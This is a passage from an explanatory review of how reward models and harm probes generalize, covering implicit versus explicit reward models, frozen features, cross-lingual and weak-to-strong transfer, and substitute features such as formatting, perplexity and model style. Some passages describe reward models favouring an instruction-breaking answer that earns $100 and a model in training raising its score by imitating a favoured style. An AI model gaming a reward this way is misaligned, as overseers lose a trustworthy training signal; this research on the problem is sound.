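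These figures use thresholds calculated from the test prompts themselves, and a developer can't calculate such a threshold for a kind of harm without labelled examples of it. In Tsatsos's experiments, the probes' default threshold flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench and at most 3% of Alpaca prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench, because those scored lower overall. A similar shift in scores may explain part of the very low accuracy that Wang and colleagues found on HarmBench and AdvBench, since they tested the probes at a fixed threshold.

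## How the design of a reward model affects its transfer

A reward model only has to give the better of two responses the higher score, without the threshold that a harm detector needs. It must still rank responses unlike those that annotators compared, because the outputs of the language model it helps to train change during training. How accurately it ranks them depends partly on how it computes its scores.

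### Explicit and implicit scores

An explicit reward model applies a linear readout, the reward head u, to the representation h(x, y) of a prompt and response. An implicit reward model has no reward head. It scores a response by how much training has changed the probability that the language model would write it:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the trained model, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β is a positive constant. Every response starts with a score of 0 because the two models are identical at first. If training doubles a response's probability and β is 0.1, the score becomes 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

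This formula comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A language model trained this way can also rank responses, and some developers use it to label new pairs for further training.

The two designs can start from the same language model and use the same pairs and Bradley–Terry loss, but several studies had found that implicit models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately. To find the cause, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a pair of responses changes the score of a third response.

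### One training step

The calculation assumes that the network's representations stay fixed and only the last layer learns. Suppose the model trains on a preferred response y+ and a rejected response y− to the prompt x. Let g be the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong order, which is 0.18 if the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. For an explicit model, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds ηg(h(x, y+) − h(x, y−)) to the reward head. The score of any other response y′ to a prompt x′ therefore changes by

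Δr(x′, y′) = ηg · h(x′, y′)·(h(x, y+) − h(x, y−))

The wording of the responses affects the score of y′ only through their representations. The score rises if the representation of y′ has a larger inner product with the preferred response's representation than with the rejected response's, even if y′ shares no words with either.

The simplest case for an implicit model is a one-token response. The log-odds between two tokens are h(x)·(γ(y+) − γ(y−)), where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. The training step adds ηgβh(x) to γ(y+), subtracts the same amount from γ(y−), and leaves the vectors of all other tokens unchanged.

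Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and we train the model to prefer "Yes" to "No". We then test whether it also prefers "sure" to "never". To simplify the arithmetic, we assume these four words are the only possible responses. For the explicit model, we also assume that words of agreement share a component c and words of disagreement share −c, with the same lengths as in the dog example (|c|² = 1 and S = 9). The table shows how one training step changes each score. The two columns of changes use different units, so changes can be compared only within a column.

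| Response | Probability before training | Change in explicit score (units of ηg) | Change in implicit score (units of ηgβ²\|h(x)\|²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +11 | +0.8 |
| No | 0.2 | −11 | −1.2 |
| sure | 0.3 | +2 | −0.2 |
| never | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

In the explicit model, the gap between the seen pair, "Yes" and "No", grows by 22, and the gap between the new pair, "sure" and "never", grows by 4. That is 18% of the seen pair's gain, the same share as for the Dalmatian with one training breed. In the implicit model, "sure" and "never" remain tied. The score of "sure" falls, although it means the same as "Yes", because raising "Yes" removes more probability from the other words than lowering "No" adds back.

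For longer responses, the change in an implicit score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the representations of the text before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = m − a − b + o

Here m is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, a is the probability of the new token in the training token's place, and b is the probability of the training token in the new token's place. The last term, o, measures how much the model's predictions at the two places overlap by multiplying the two probabilities of each token in the vocabulary and adding up the products. Contributions from the preferred response count positively and those from the rejected response count negatively.

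For "sure" and "Yes" in the example, ρ is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4. For "sure" and "No" it is −0.2, and the difference, −0.4 − (−0.2), is the −0.2 in the table. ρ is always positive when the tokens match. When they differ it can be negative, especially if each token would be likely in the other's place, as synonyms typically are. Training an implicit model to prefer one response can therefore lower its score for a paraphrase of that response.

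### When each model succeeds or fails

Razin and colleagues formalize the example as a theorem. The theorem assumes fixed representations, one-token training responses, a sufficiently small learning rate, and a training set that both models can rank perfectly. The responses in the test pairs are single tokens that never appeared as responses in training, though the prompts may have appeared in training.

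Under these conditions, gradient descent brings both models to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 0.5 at every step, because all the scores are tied and a tie counts as half. Better representations would not help, because the vectors of the test tokens never change.

After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that the maximum-margin readout for the training pairs would rank correctly. The theorem guarantees success if the representations of "Yes" and "sure" have a suitable common component, but gives no guarantee otherwise.

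An experiment with short sentences tested the prediction without holding the representations fixed. The prompts asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". After training on 80 prompts, both explicit and implicit reward models were 100% accurate on 40 new prompts with the original responses. On paraphrased responses such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models remained 100% accurate, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%. These figures are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

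One would expect 50% from the theorem, so the implicit models had reversed the ranking. Negative coefficients could cause this. The choice of sentences may also have contributed, since both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", and only rejected responses began with that word in training. The experiment used only two paraphrases on each side, so the size of the failure may not be typical.

### Changes of wording and changes of subject

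In a larger set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat, or 1,000 pairs of solutions from RewardMATH. To change the wording but not the content, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. A manual check found that 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. They also tested the reward models on RewardMATH and on the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench, a standard test collection for reward models. The table gives average ranking accuracy in percent.

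| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics | New RewardMATH examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
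| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Explicit models did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. Their lead on new chat examples is consistent with this, since new examples on a familiar subject differ mostly in wording. The clearest evidence comes from RewardBench mathematics, where implicit models were 73.7% accurate after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on mathematics. One would expect this result if they had learned which tokens were typical of good solutions in RewardMATH.

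When the subject changed between training and testing, implicit models matched or beat explicit ones, but in some cases they matched only because both failed. After training on mathematics, neither design ranked chat responses better than chance. Implicit models did better on code, and on mathematics after training on chat. The theory doesn't predict this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause as an open question.

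A third design asks the language model whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. On paraphrased chat it was 66.7% accurate, close to the explicit models. So a score can depend on the probability of a word without being fragile to paraphrasing. The scored word is always "Yes", whatever the response says, so the score for a paraphrase doesn't depend on the probabilities of tokens that training left out.

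Besides differing in accuracy, the explicit models put a larger gap between the scores of the two responses on most tests, relative to the overall spread of their scores. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that larger gaps make it easier to train a language model on the scores.

### Generating and verifying

Others had suggested a different reason for the weakness of implicit models. Raising a response's score means raising its probability, so an implicit model apparently has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. If writing a correct answer is harder than checking one, having to learn both could make the model less accurate.

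Razin and colleagues prove that a language model can learn to rank responses correctly without becoming much more likely to generate correct ones. They multiply the original model's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1. Every correct response now scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β), which is about 2.7 if δ equals β. In that case, a model that originally produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts would still do so less than three times in a billion, even though it would rank every pair correctly.

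The proof shows that such a model exists, and an experiment tested whether training produces one. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, an implicit model based on Pythia-1B was 99.3% accurate on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When the implicit model had to produce routes itself, with one attempt per network, none was correct.

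The wording in this task didn't change between training and test, so the task doesn't measure how models handle paraphrases. But it shows that an implicit model can evaluate text very accurately even when it can't generate that text.

Two smaller differences between the designs could also have affected the results. An implicit score depends on the representations at every token, while an explicit score normally uses only the last token's representation. Also, only the implicit score subtracts a reference probability. Razin and colleagues tested an explicit model that averages over all tokens and an implicit model without the reference, both based on Llama-3.1-8B, and the results followed the same pattern as before.

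### Earlier comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already compared the two designs on a larger scale. They trained both on each of three preference datasets and tested them on five others, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons on new examples from the training dataset and in over 90% on the other datasets. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

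Two of those shifts were more controlled, and the implicit model did worse on both. In one, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts stayed the same but a different language model wrote the responses.

Lin and colleagues' results partly conflict with those of Razin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code. The explicit model was 83% accurate and the implicit one 72%, whereas the implicit model scored higher in the table above. After training on Arena, a collection of chatbot conversations, the implicit model did better, at 74% against 62%. One possible reason for the conflict is the amount of data, since Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Razin and colleagues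 on 2,000. The advantage of implicit models on a new subject is therefore much less certain than their weakness on new wording.

*Direct Preference Optimization* had reported a more favourable result. A model trained with that method on Reddit summaries was tested on news articles, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference ones in up to 36% of cases, compared with 26% for a model trained with an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning. But that test measured how well the models wrote, and a model can write good summaries without ranking other people's summaries well.

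The accuracy of the ranking can still affect what a model learns to write. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B in several rounds, using a reward model to choose the best and worst of Gemma's responses as new training pairs. After two rounds with the explicit reward model, Gemma won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, against 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Preserving the pretrained representation

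An explicit reward model's representation limits how well it transfers, and training changes that representation. A new reward head starts with random weights, so the early training steps can distort features that the language model learned from far more text. In the image experiments on Living-17, freezing good pretrained features gave higher accuracy on held-out kinds than fine-tuning them.

Reward models work badly when their pretrained features are left unchanged. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen Gemma-2B and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. The frozen version was the least accurate of all the methods, both on the training distribution and on two other test sets. The pretrained features evidently need some adjustment before a classifier can use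 them to judge quality.

Their own method is a compromise. The network keeps its original output layer for predicting text and gets a reward head beside it, both using the same representation. Training minimises

(1 − α) · (Bradley–Terry loss) + α · (text-generation loss)

In the simplest version, the second loss rewards the network for giving high probability to the preferred responses. The representation must then stay useful for writing text while it becomes useful for scoring. The table shows accuracy in percent. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

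| Training pairs | Method | New examples | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

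With 400,000 training pairs, the extra loss added about 1 point on new examples from the training distribution but 6 points on HHH-Alignment. Training with the extra loss on only 40,000 pairs gave better results on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench than ordinary fine-tuning on 400,000, though slightly worse results on new examples from the training distribution. Averaging three separately trained reward models also helped, but less, and it required three times as much training.

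Yang and colleagues also tried using the loss that trains an implicit reward model as the second loss. With 400,000 pairs, this version did about as well as the simple one, scoring 79.2% on HHH-Alignment. A loss that produces a fragile reward model on its own therefore improved an explicit model when used only to shape the representation. This fits the account of Razin and colleagues, in which implicit models are weaker because they compute the score from the response's own tokens.

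### From English to other languages

Translation changes nearly every token of a response but little of its meaning, so it is a natural test for explicit models. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B, and tested the models on translations of RewardBench.

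Models trained on English were on average 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate in each of the four languages than models trained on the language of the test. The one large exception was ordinary Chinese chat, where the English-trained Llama model was 55% accurate and the Chinese-trained one 69%, with a similar gap for Qwen. Higher accuracy on Chinese reasoning offset this loss, with the English-trained Llama model at 79% and the Chinese-trained one at 53%.

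To explain the advantage of English, Hong and colleagues took passages in five languages and measured how similarly each model represented the translations. Training on English changed this similarity least relative to the original language model, while training on Korean made the translations most alike. They conclude that English training works better because it preserves the original representation. But the measure is ambiguous, because a reward model that ignores language should represent translations alike, so greater similarity could be a good sign. A simpler possible explanation is that only the English model trained on the original text, while the others trained on machine translations that may contain errors.

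A reward model trained in English can score lower in other languages. ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 90% on the English test, 80% in Spanish and 70% in Chinese.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested whether a reward model trained in one language transfers well enough to improve a language model that writes in another. The tests covered summaries in six languages and dialogue in three. For the best pairs of languages, human judges preferred the guided model to the unguided one in more than 70% of cases. Over all 30 pairs of different languages in the summary task, an AI judge preferred the guided model 58.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% when the reward model was trained on data translated into the target language.

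Sometimes a reward model trained on another language even did better than one trained on the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to favour particular words, and that a language model can exploit this when it writes in the same language but rarely uses those words when it writes in another. To test this, they predicted each reward model's scores from word counts alone, which explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. The difference fits their explanation but is too small to be strong evidence for it. The high figures suggest that explicit reward models also depend heavily on individual words, or on qualities that go along with them.

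### Students trained on a weaker model's preferences

In the studies so far, the training labels came from people or from a strong AI judge. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels the data for a larger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, and they count it as a success if the larger model becomes more accurate than the small one.

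Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether that success carries over to other datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the original labels of half the training data, then used it to label the other half. They trained an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters on only those new labels, and tested it on new pairs from the same dataset and from the other two datasets about the same quality.

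Success on the training dataset did not reliably predict success on other datasets. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on that dataset and by 5.8 on HelpSteer3, but by only 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A Qwen student trained with a method that encourages confident predictions beat its supervisor on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, but scored 0.4 points below it on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Any one difference this small could be due to chance.

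Students trained in the standard way fell short of strong models trained on the original labels by 1.0 point on the training dataset and by 6.4 points on the others. About 1.2 of the 6.4 points came from the weak labels. The other 5.2 remained even when the student's training data had the original labels, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset and would affect ordinary reward models too.

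Le and colleagues also tried to preserve the pretrained representation, but more directly than Yang and colleagues. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and penalizes the squared distance between the student's last-layer activations and the copy's on the tokens of each response. For Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, the gain over the supervisor rose from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback.

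Stopping training early did not have the same effect, with gains of 3.8 and 6.3 points on those two datasets. Penalizing changes to the network's weights instead of its activations gave gains of 4.2 and 9.0 points, which was better than the activation penalty on one dataset and much worse on the other. Of the three strengths tested for the penalty in ANCHOR, the weakest worked best, which is consistent with the poor results of fully frozen features.

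Across all datasets and both model families, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. It reduced the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, removing most of the shortfall due to weak labels but none of that due to the change of dataset. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 remained 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not close this gap. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and annotators' standards, so part of the loss may come from disagreement about what counts as helpful, which no representation of the responses could resolve.

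## Features reward models use in place of the intended category

A reward model can rank responses on a new subject correctly without having learned the quality that annotators judged. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. For each of 69 combinations of datasets, they fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, an open language model, as a reward model on one dataset, the source, and tested it on the other, the target. The intended category was responses that follow the instruction, so the better response in each pair was the one that did.

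In one impressive result, a model trained on Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

### The elicitation measure

When a reward model does badly on a target dataset, either the training failed to transfer or the language model lacked the knowledge to begin with. To separate these explanations, Clymer and colleagues divide one accuracy by another:

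elicitation = S / T

S is the model's accuracy on the target after training on source data. T estimates the best accuracy it can reach on the target, using the most successful training method and target data. Elicitation is S divided by T. When the source was Python and the target was history, S was 0.84 and elicitation was 0.87, so T was about 0.97. The model trained on Python got 16% of the history pairs wrong, and training on history would have removed about 13 of the 16 percentage points.

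A model that guesses gets an S of 0.5, which here gives an elicitation of 0.52 rather than zero. T can also be too high as a measure of what the model could already do, because training on target data can teach a new skill. Clymer and colleagues suspect this happened with their logic puzzles, on which even a 7-billion-parameter model reached 99%.

### Pairs on which two rules disagree

The history result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction, or to detect some other feature that good answers about Python and history share.

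A test can show whether a reward model uses the intended category or a substitute feature only if it contains pairs on which the two favour different responses. Suppose they agree on 90% of the pairs in an ordinary test. A model that uses only the substitute feature scores 90%, which looks like success, but it gets the other 10% all wrong. Tests with yellow objects had the same weakness, because the maze agents that detected only green light could pass them too.

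Clymer and colleagues built several datasets of such pairs. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks, forbids answering in capitals, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer in capitals, which broke the instruction but would earn the money. When the instructions asked for a wrong answer, the models tended to prefer the right one. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise a persona common in internet text, someone who is usually helpful and accurate but also has human motives.

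### Low perplexity

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model would be to write a given text. Good answers tend to have lower perplexity than bad ones, because there are many more ways to get an answer wrong than right. In the source datasets for shifts such as Python to history, choosing the response with lower perplexity gave the right answer 78% of the time, without any fine-tuning.

A preference for predictable text could explain both the success on history and the failure with the $100 offer. A model that learned this preference from Python would also favour correct history answers. It would go wrong when the disobedient response is the more predictable one, as it may be with the $100 offer if people in internet text usually take the money.

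The data support part of this account. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.7 with that of the low-perplexity rule. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of the target pairs and with the correct labels on 66%.

Clymer and colleagues doubt that perplexity is the whole explanation. If a model learned from its source data to prefer low-perplexity responses, it should share more errors with that rule when the rule works better on the source, but this correlation was only 0.2. When they trained models on sources where low perplexity was a poor guide, the correlation between the models' accuracy and the rule's accuracy disappeared, whereas it should have turned negative if the models had learned the opposite rule. The researchers suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features that are prominent in pretraining text, such as a helpful persona, and that these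 features happen to go with low perplexity. They describe their evidence for this as weak.

Larger models did better when trained on one subject and tested on an unrelated one, but on average they did no better on the datasets designed to expose a substitute feature.

### Reading the representation directly

A language model might represent instruction-following internally even if fine-tuning teaches it to reward something else. Clymer and colleagues therefore compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods that look for a direction in the model's activations, using 15 of the hardest shifts. They scored each method by (S − Z) / T, where Z is the accuracy of the low-perplexity rule. The best method, mass mean shift, uses the difference between the average activations for good and bad responses as its direction. It scored 12%, compared with 4% for fine-tuning and a ceiling of about 48%. On 6 of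 the 15 shifts, it was close to chance or worse.

The linear model of dogs and cats suggests why. If the good responses in the source data both follow the instruction and fit the internet persona, the persona accompanies instruction-following just as grass accompanies every training dog. The difference between the averages then contains both features, and the persona can outweigh the instruction when the two conflict, as they do with the $100 offer. Reading the activations directly doesn't help, because the source labels never distinguish the two features.

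Labels that distinguish the intended category from the feature used in its place can help a great deal. In some distribution shifts, replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the target distribution greatly changed the result. But a model still preferred short responses when the longer response was better in 10% of its training pairs and the shorter one was better in the rest.

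### Values inherited from the base model

More direct evidence has since supported the idea that pretraining determines which features a reward model picks up. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reward model's scores reflect only the preferences in its training data or also the language model it started from. If the scores reflected only the data, reward models trained on the same preferences but from different language models would agree.

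Christian and colleagues first examined ten public reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Psychologists have compiled lists of words about individual achievement, or agency, such as "success", and words about relationships, or communion, such as "love". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the prompts asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

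The same difference exists in the language models before any reward training. To find the words on which two language models differ most, Christian and colleagues used a variant of the implicit reward. If p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, the word's score is

½(p + q) · ln(q / p)

Multiplying the log ratio by the average of a word's two probabilities keeps very rare words from dominating the score. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of only 0.0000035, while a word that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.21. On the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between a Llama and a Gemma model.

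Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using the same data and settings for each. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in how the models ranked the two groups of words narrowed early in training but did not close. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset largely removed the gap. Reward models based on Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, still differed from the Gemma and Llama models after 100,000 pairs.

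There was also a large gap between the Gemma- and Llama-based reward models that Yang, Ding and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models used the additional text-generation loss that improved accuracy on new datasets, so preserving the pretrained representation may also preserve its values. However, the comparison was not controlled, because the training data also differed from those in the other experiments. Nobody can say whether love or freedom is the correct answer, so these results measure the base model's influence rather than an error rate.

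### Formatting

For questions with right and wrong answers, researchers can measure how often a substitute feature causes an error. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies Markdown formatting, such as bold type, headings and lists. The intended category is a correct and useful response, and the test to distinguish it from formatting compares a well-formatted wrong answer with a plain correct one.

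Let a be the amount by which content alone raises the correct response's score above the incorrect one's, and let f be the bonus for better formatting. RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, has three kinds of comparison:

- Easy: the correct response has the better formatting, so the difference in scores is a + f.
- Normal: both have the same formatting, so the difference is a.
- Hard: the incorrect response has the better formatting, so the difference is a − f.

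A reward model from the Tulu 3 project chose the correct response in 91.9% of easy comparisons, where that response was better formatted, 73.8% of normal ones, where both were formatted equally, and 33.9% of hard ones, where the incorrect response was better formatted. If better formatting always raises a response's score, then in about 40% of cases the model would choose correctly when the formatting was equal but wrongly when the incorrect response was better formatted. The average of the three scores, 66.5%, does not show this.

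Sun and colleagues looked for the source of the bonus using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. Researchers can often tell what a feature detects from the texts that activate it most. They can also set a feature to zero and rebuild the activations without it.

Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and looked for features that were consistently more active with Markdown. One such feature responded to the asterisks that mark bold type. Most of the strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3, but the search covered only the first ten layers. Formatting features may also exist in later layers, where the autoencoders, which came from the underlying language model, reproduced the reward model's activations poorly.

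Removing ten of these features from each of six reward models raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 7.3 points on average, but lowered it by 5.1 points on easy comparisons and 1.0 on normal ones. The average accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 42 points to about 30.

Sun and colleagues also took the features they had found in one reward model, Skywork, and removed them from the five others, all built on the same Llama model or its instruction-tuned version. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the removal.

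| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8 → 75.9 | 73.4 → 70.0 | 47.5 → 56.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 72.7 | 73.7 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 67.9 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 72.4 | 73.3 → 70.1 | 51.0 → 52.3 |
| Instruct-RM | 90.7 → 75.9 | 75.8 → 75.7 | 43.8 → 52.0 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 |

Accuracy on hard comparisons rose in all five models, which suggests that the models share some of the features that detect formatting. But overall accuracy fell in four. Tulu had the largest gain on hard comparisons and ended up better on them than on easy ones, so good formatting now tended to count against a response. Its accuracy on normal comparisons also fell by 10 points, so the intervention had removed information about content. A gain on the separating test is therefore convincing only if accuracy does not fall when the substitute feature is the same in both responses.

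### Small changes of wording

A reward model should not change its ranking of two responses when one is reworded without changing its meaning. Implicit reward models often do so because they score a response's own tokens, but explicit ones can too. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), the researchers started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly. They found the words that most affected its scores and had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms or similar phrases, repeating this until the ranking reversed. They kept only the pairs whose ranking they could reverse, so the experiment shows that such rewordings exist but not how often ordinary rewording causes an error.

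The researchers then used a classifier to distinguish the reworded pairs from the originals. It was right 50.9% of the time with the raw activations of a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as often as by guessing, and 94.6% of the time with sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers take this as evidence that a small set of unstable features causes the reversals. The classifier may instead have detected GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o wrote the reworded pairs but not the originals. Rewordings that left the ranking unchanged would be a useful control.

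Correcting the errors was harder than detecting the rewording. Suppressing the most affected features restored the right ranking in 29.5% of the reworded pairs but reversed 14% of the rankings that had been correct on unaltered pairs. A learned correction to the score reversed fewer of those correct rankings (6%) but also fixed fewer of the reworded pairs (20.5%).

The learned correction worked much better, at 81.3%, when the researchers reversed the ranking by adding a warning to the better response and the sentence "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. This second test distinguishes the intended category from the substitute less clearly, because a warning that an answer may be misleading is arguably part of the answer's content.

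### Which system wrote the response

Preference datasets often contain responses from several language models, some of which write better answers than others. A reward model could then learn to recognise a language model's style and score its responses by how good they usually are. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this in PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 language models. The reward model is never given the language model's name, so it can identify the language model only from the text.

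Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models from the same small Llama model on different parts of the data. Each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 of the reward models but not for the other 5. For each pair, they compared the average probability that each group gave to the user's choice. If the average were 0.90 for the reward models trained on the pair and 0.55 for the others, the difference of 0.35 would measure how much the reward models had to memorise.

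They then predicted these values from features of the responses, such as length, politeness and the system that wrote them, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Which system wrote the response was one of the strongest predictors. Pairs in which a user preferred a response from a generally less favoured system are informative because the user's judgement differs from the system's reputation. The reward models did moderately worse on these pairs if they had trained on them and much worse if they had not. The models had apparently learned a general preference for certain systems and memorised the exceptions in their training data.

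How much this effect changes accuracy is unknown. Verhoeven and colleagues report contributions to a statistical prediction, which explained about half of the variation on held-out pairs, and they caution that these are associations, not causes. A preference for certain systems is also partly justified, since users tended to prefer the same systems that the reward models favoured. The preference becomes a problem when a language model in training can raise its score by imitating a favoured system's style without writing better answers.

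In a second dataset, Community Alignment, a single Llama model wrote every response, which removes this feature but leaves others. The reward models did worse there on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. In both datasets, the reward models also tended to favour longer responses on new pairs, and had to memorise the cases in which users preferred a shorter one.

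In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models, in five high-quality reward models. Those models still had the better-known biases towards long, flattering and overconfident responses.

### The same responses with different requests

Most tests of reward models assume that one response is better than another for everyone. A reward model that favors the same kind of response, largely regardless of the user's request, can do well on such tests. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model's preferences depend on the request by keeping the responses the same and changing the request.

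Each of the 1,097 test items has four responses to the same basic question, which differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each item, a language model then wrote four new prompts, each best answered by a different response. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, so a short, formal response fits best. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which calls for a long, casual response.

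A reward model that always ranks the four responses in the same order cannot beat chance on this test. The response it ranks first is the best one for only 25% of prompts. If it always ranks response A above response B, it is right about that pair when A is the best response to the prompt and wrong when B is, so its accuracy on the pair is 50%.

Among the 24 configurations that Zhou and Li tested, the highest accuracy was 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% for picking the best of four. Reward models therefore use the request, but even the most accurate one misses the best response about half the time. RMGAP also reveals weaknesses that a standard ranking can hide. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the rewording experiment, scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2, a leading general test. On RMGAP it picked the best response in only 46.6% of cases.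 The two tests differ in difficulty as well as design, so not all of the drop comes from ignoring the request.

Some models did worst on writing and others on reasoning, depending on their design. The best model on pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was right 73% of the time for chat and 66% for mathematics and code. Zhou and Li suggest that correct solutions leave less room for differences in style, so the responses are harder to tell apart. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and people checked only a random fifth of the items, so the scores may include some items where users would disagree about the best response.

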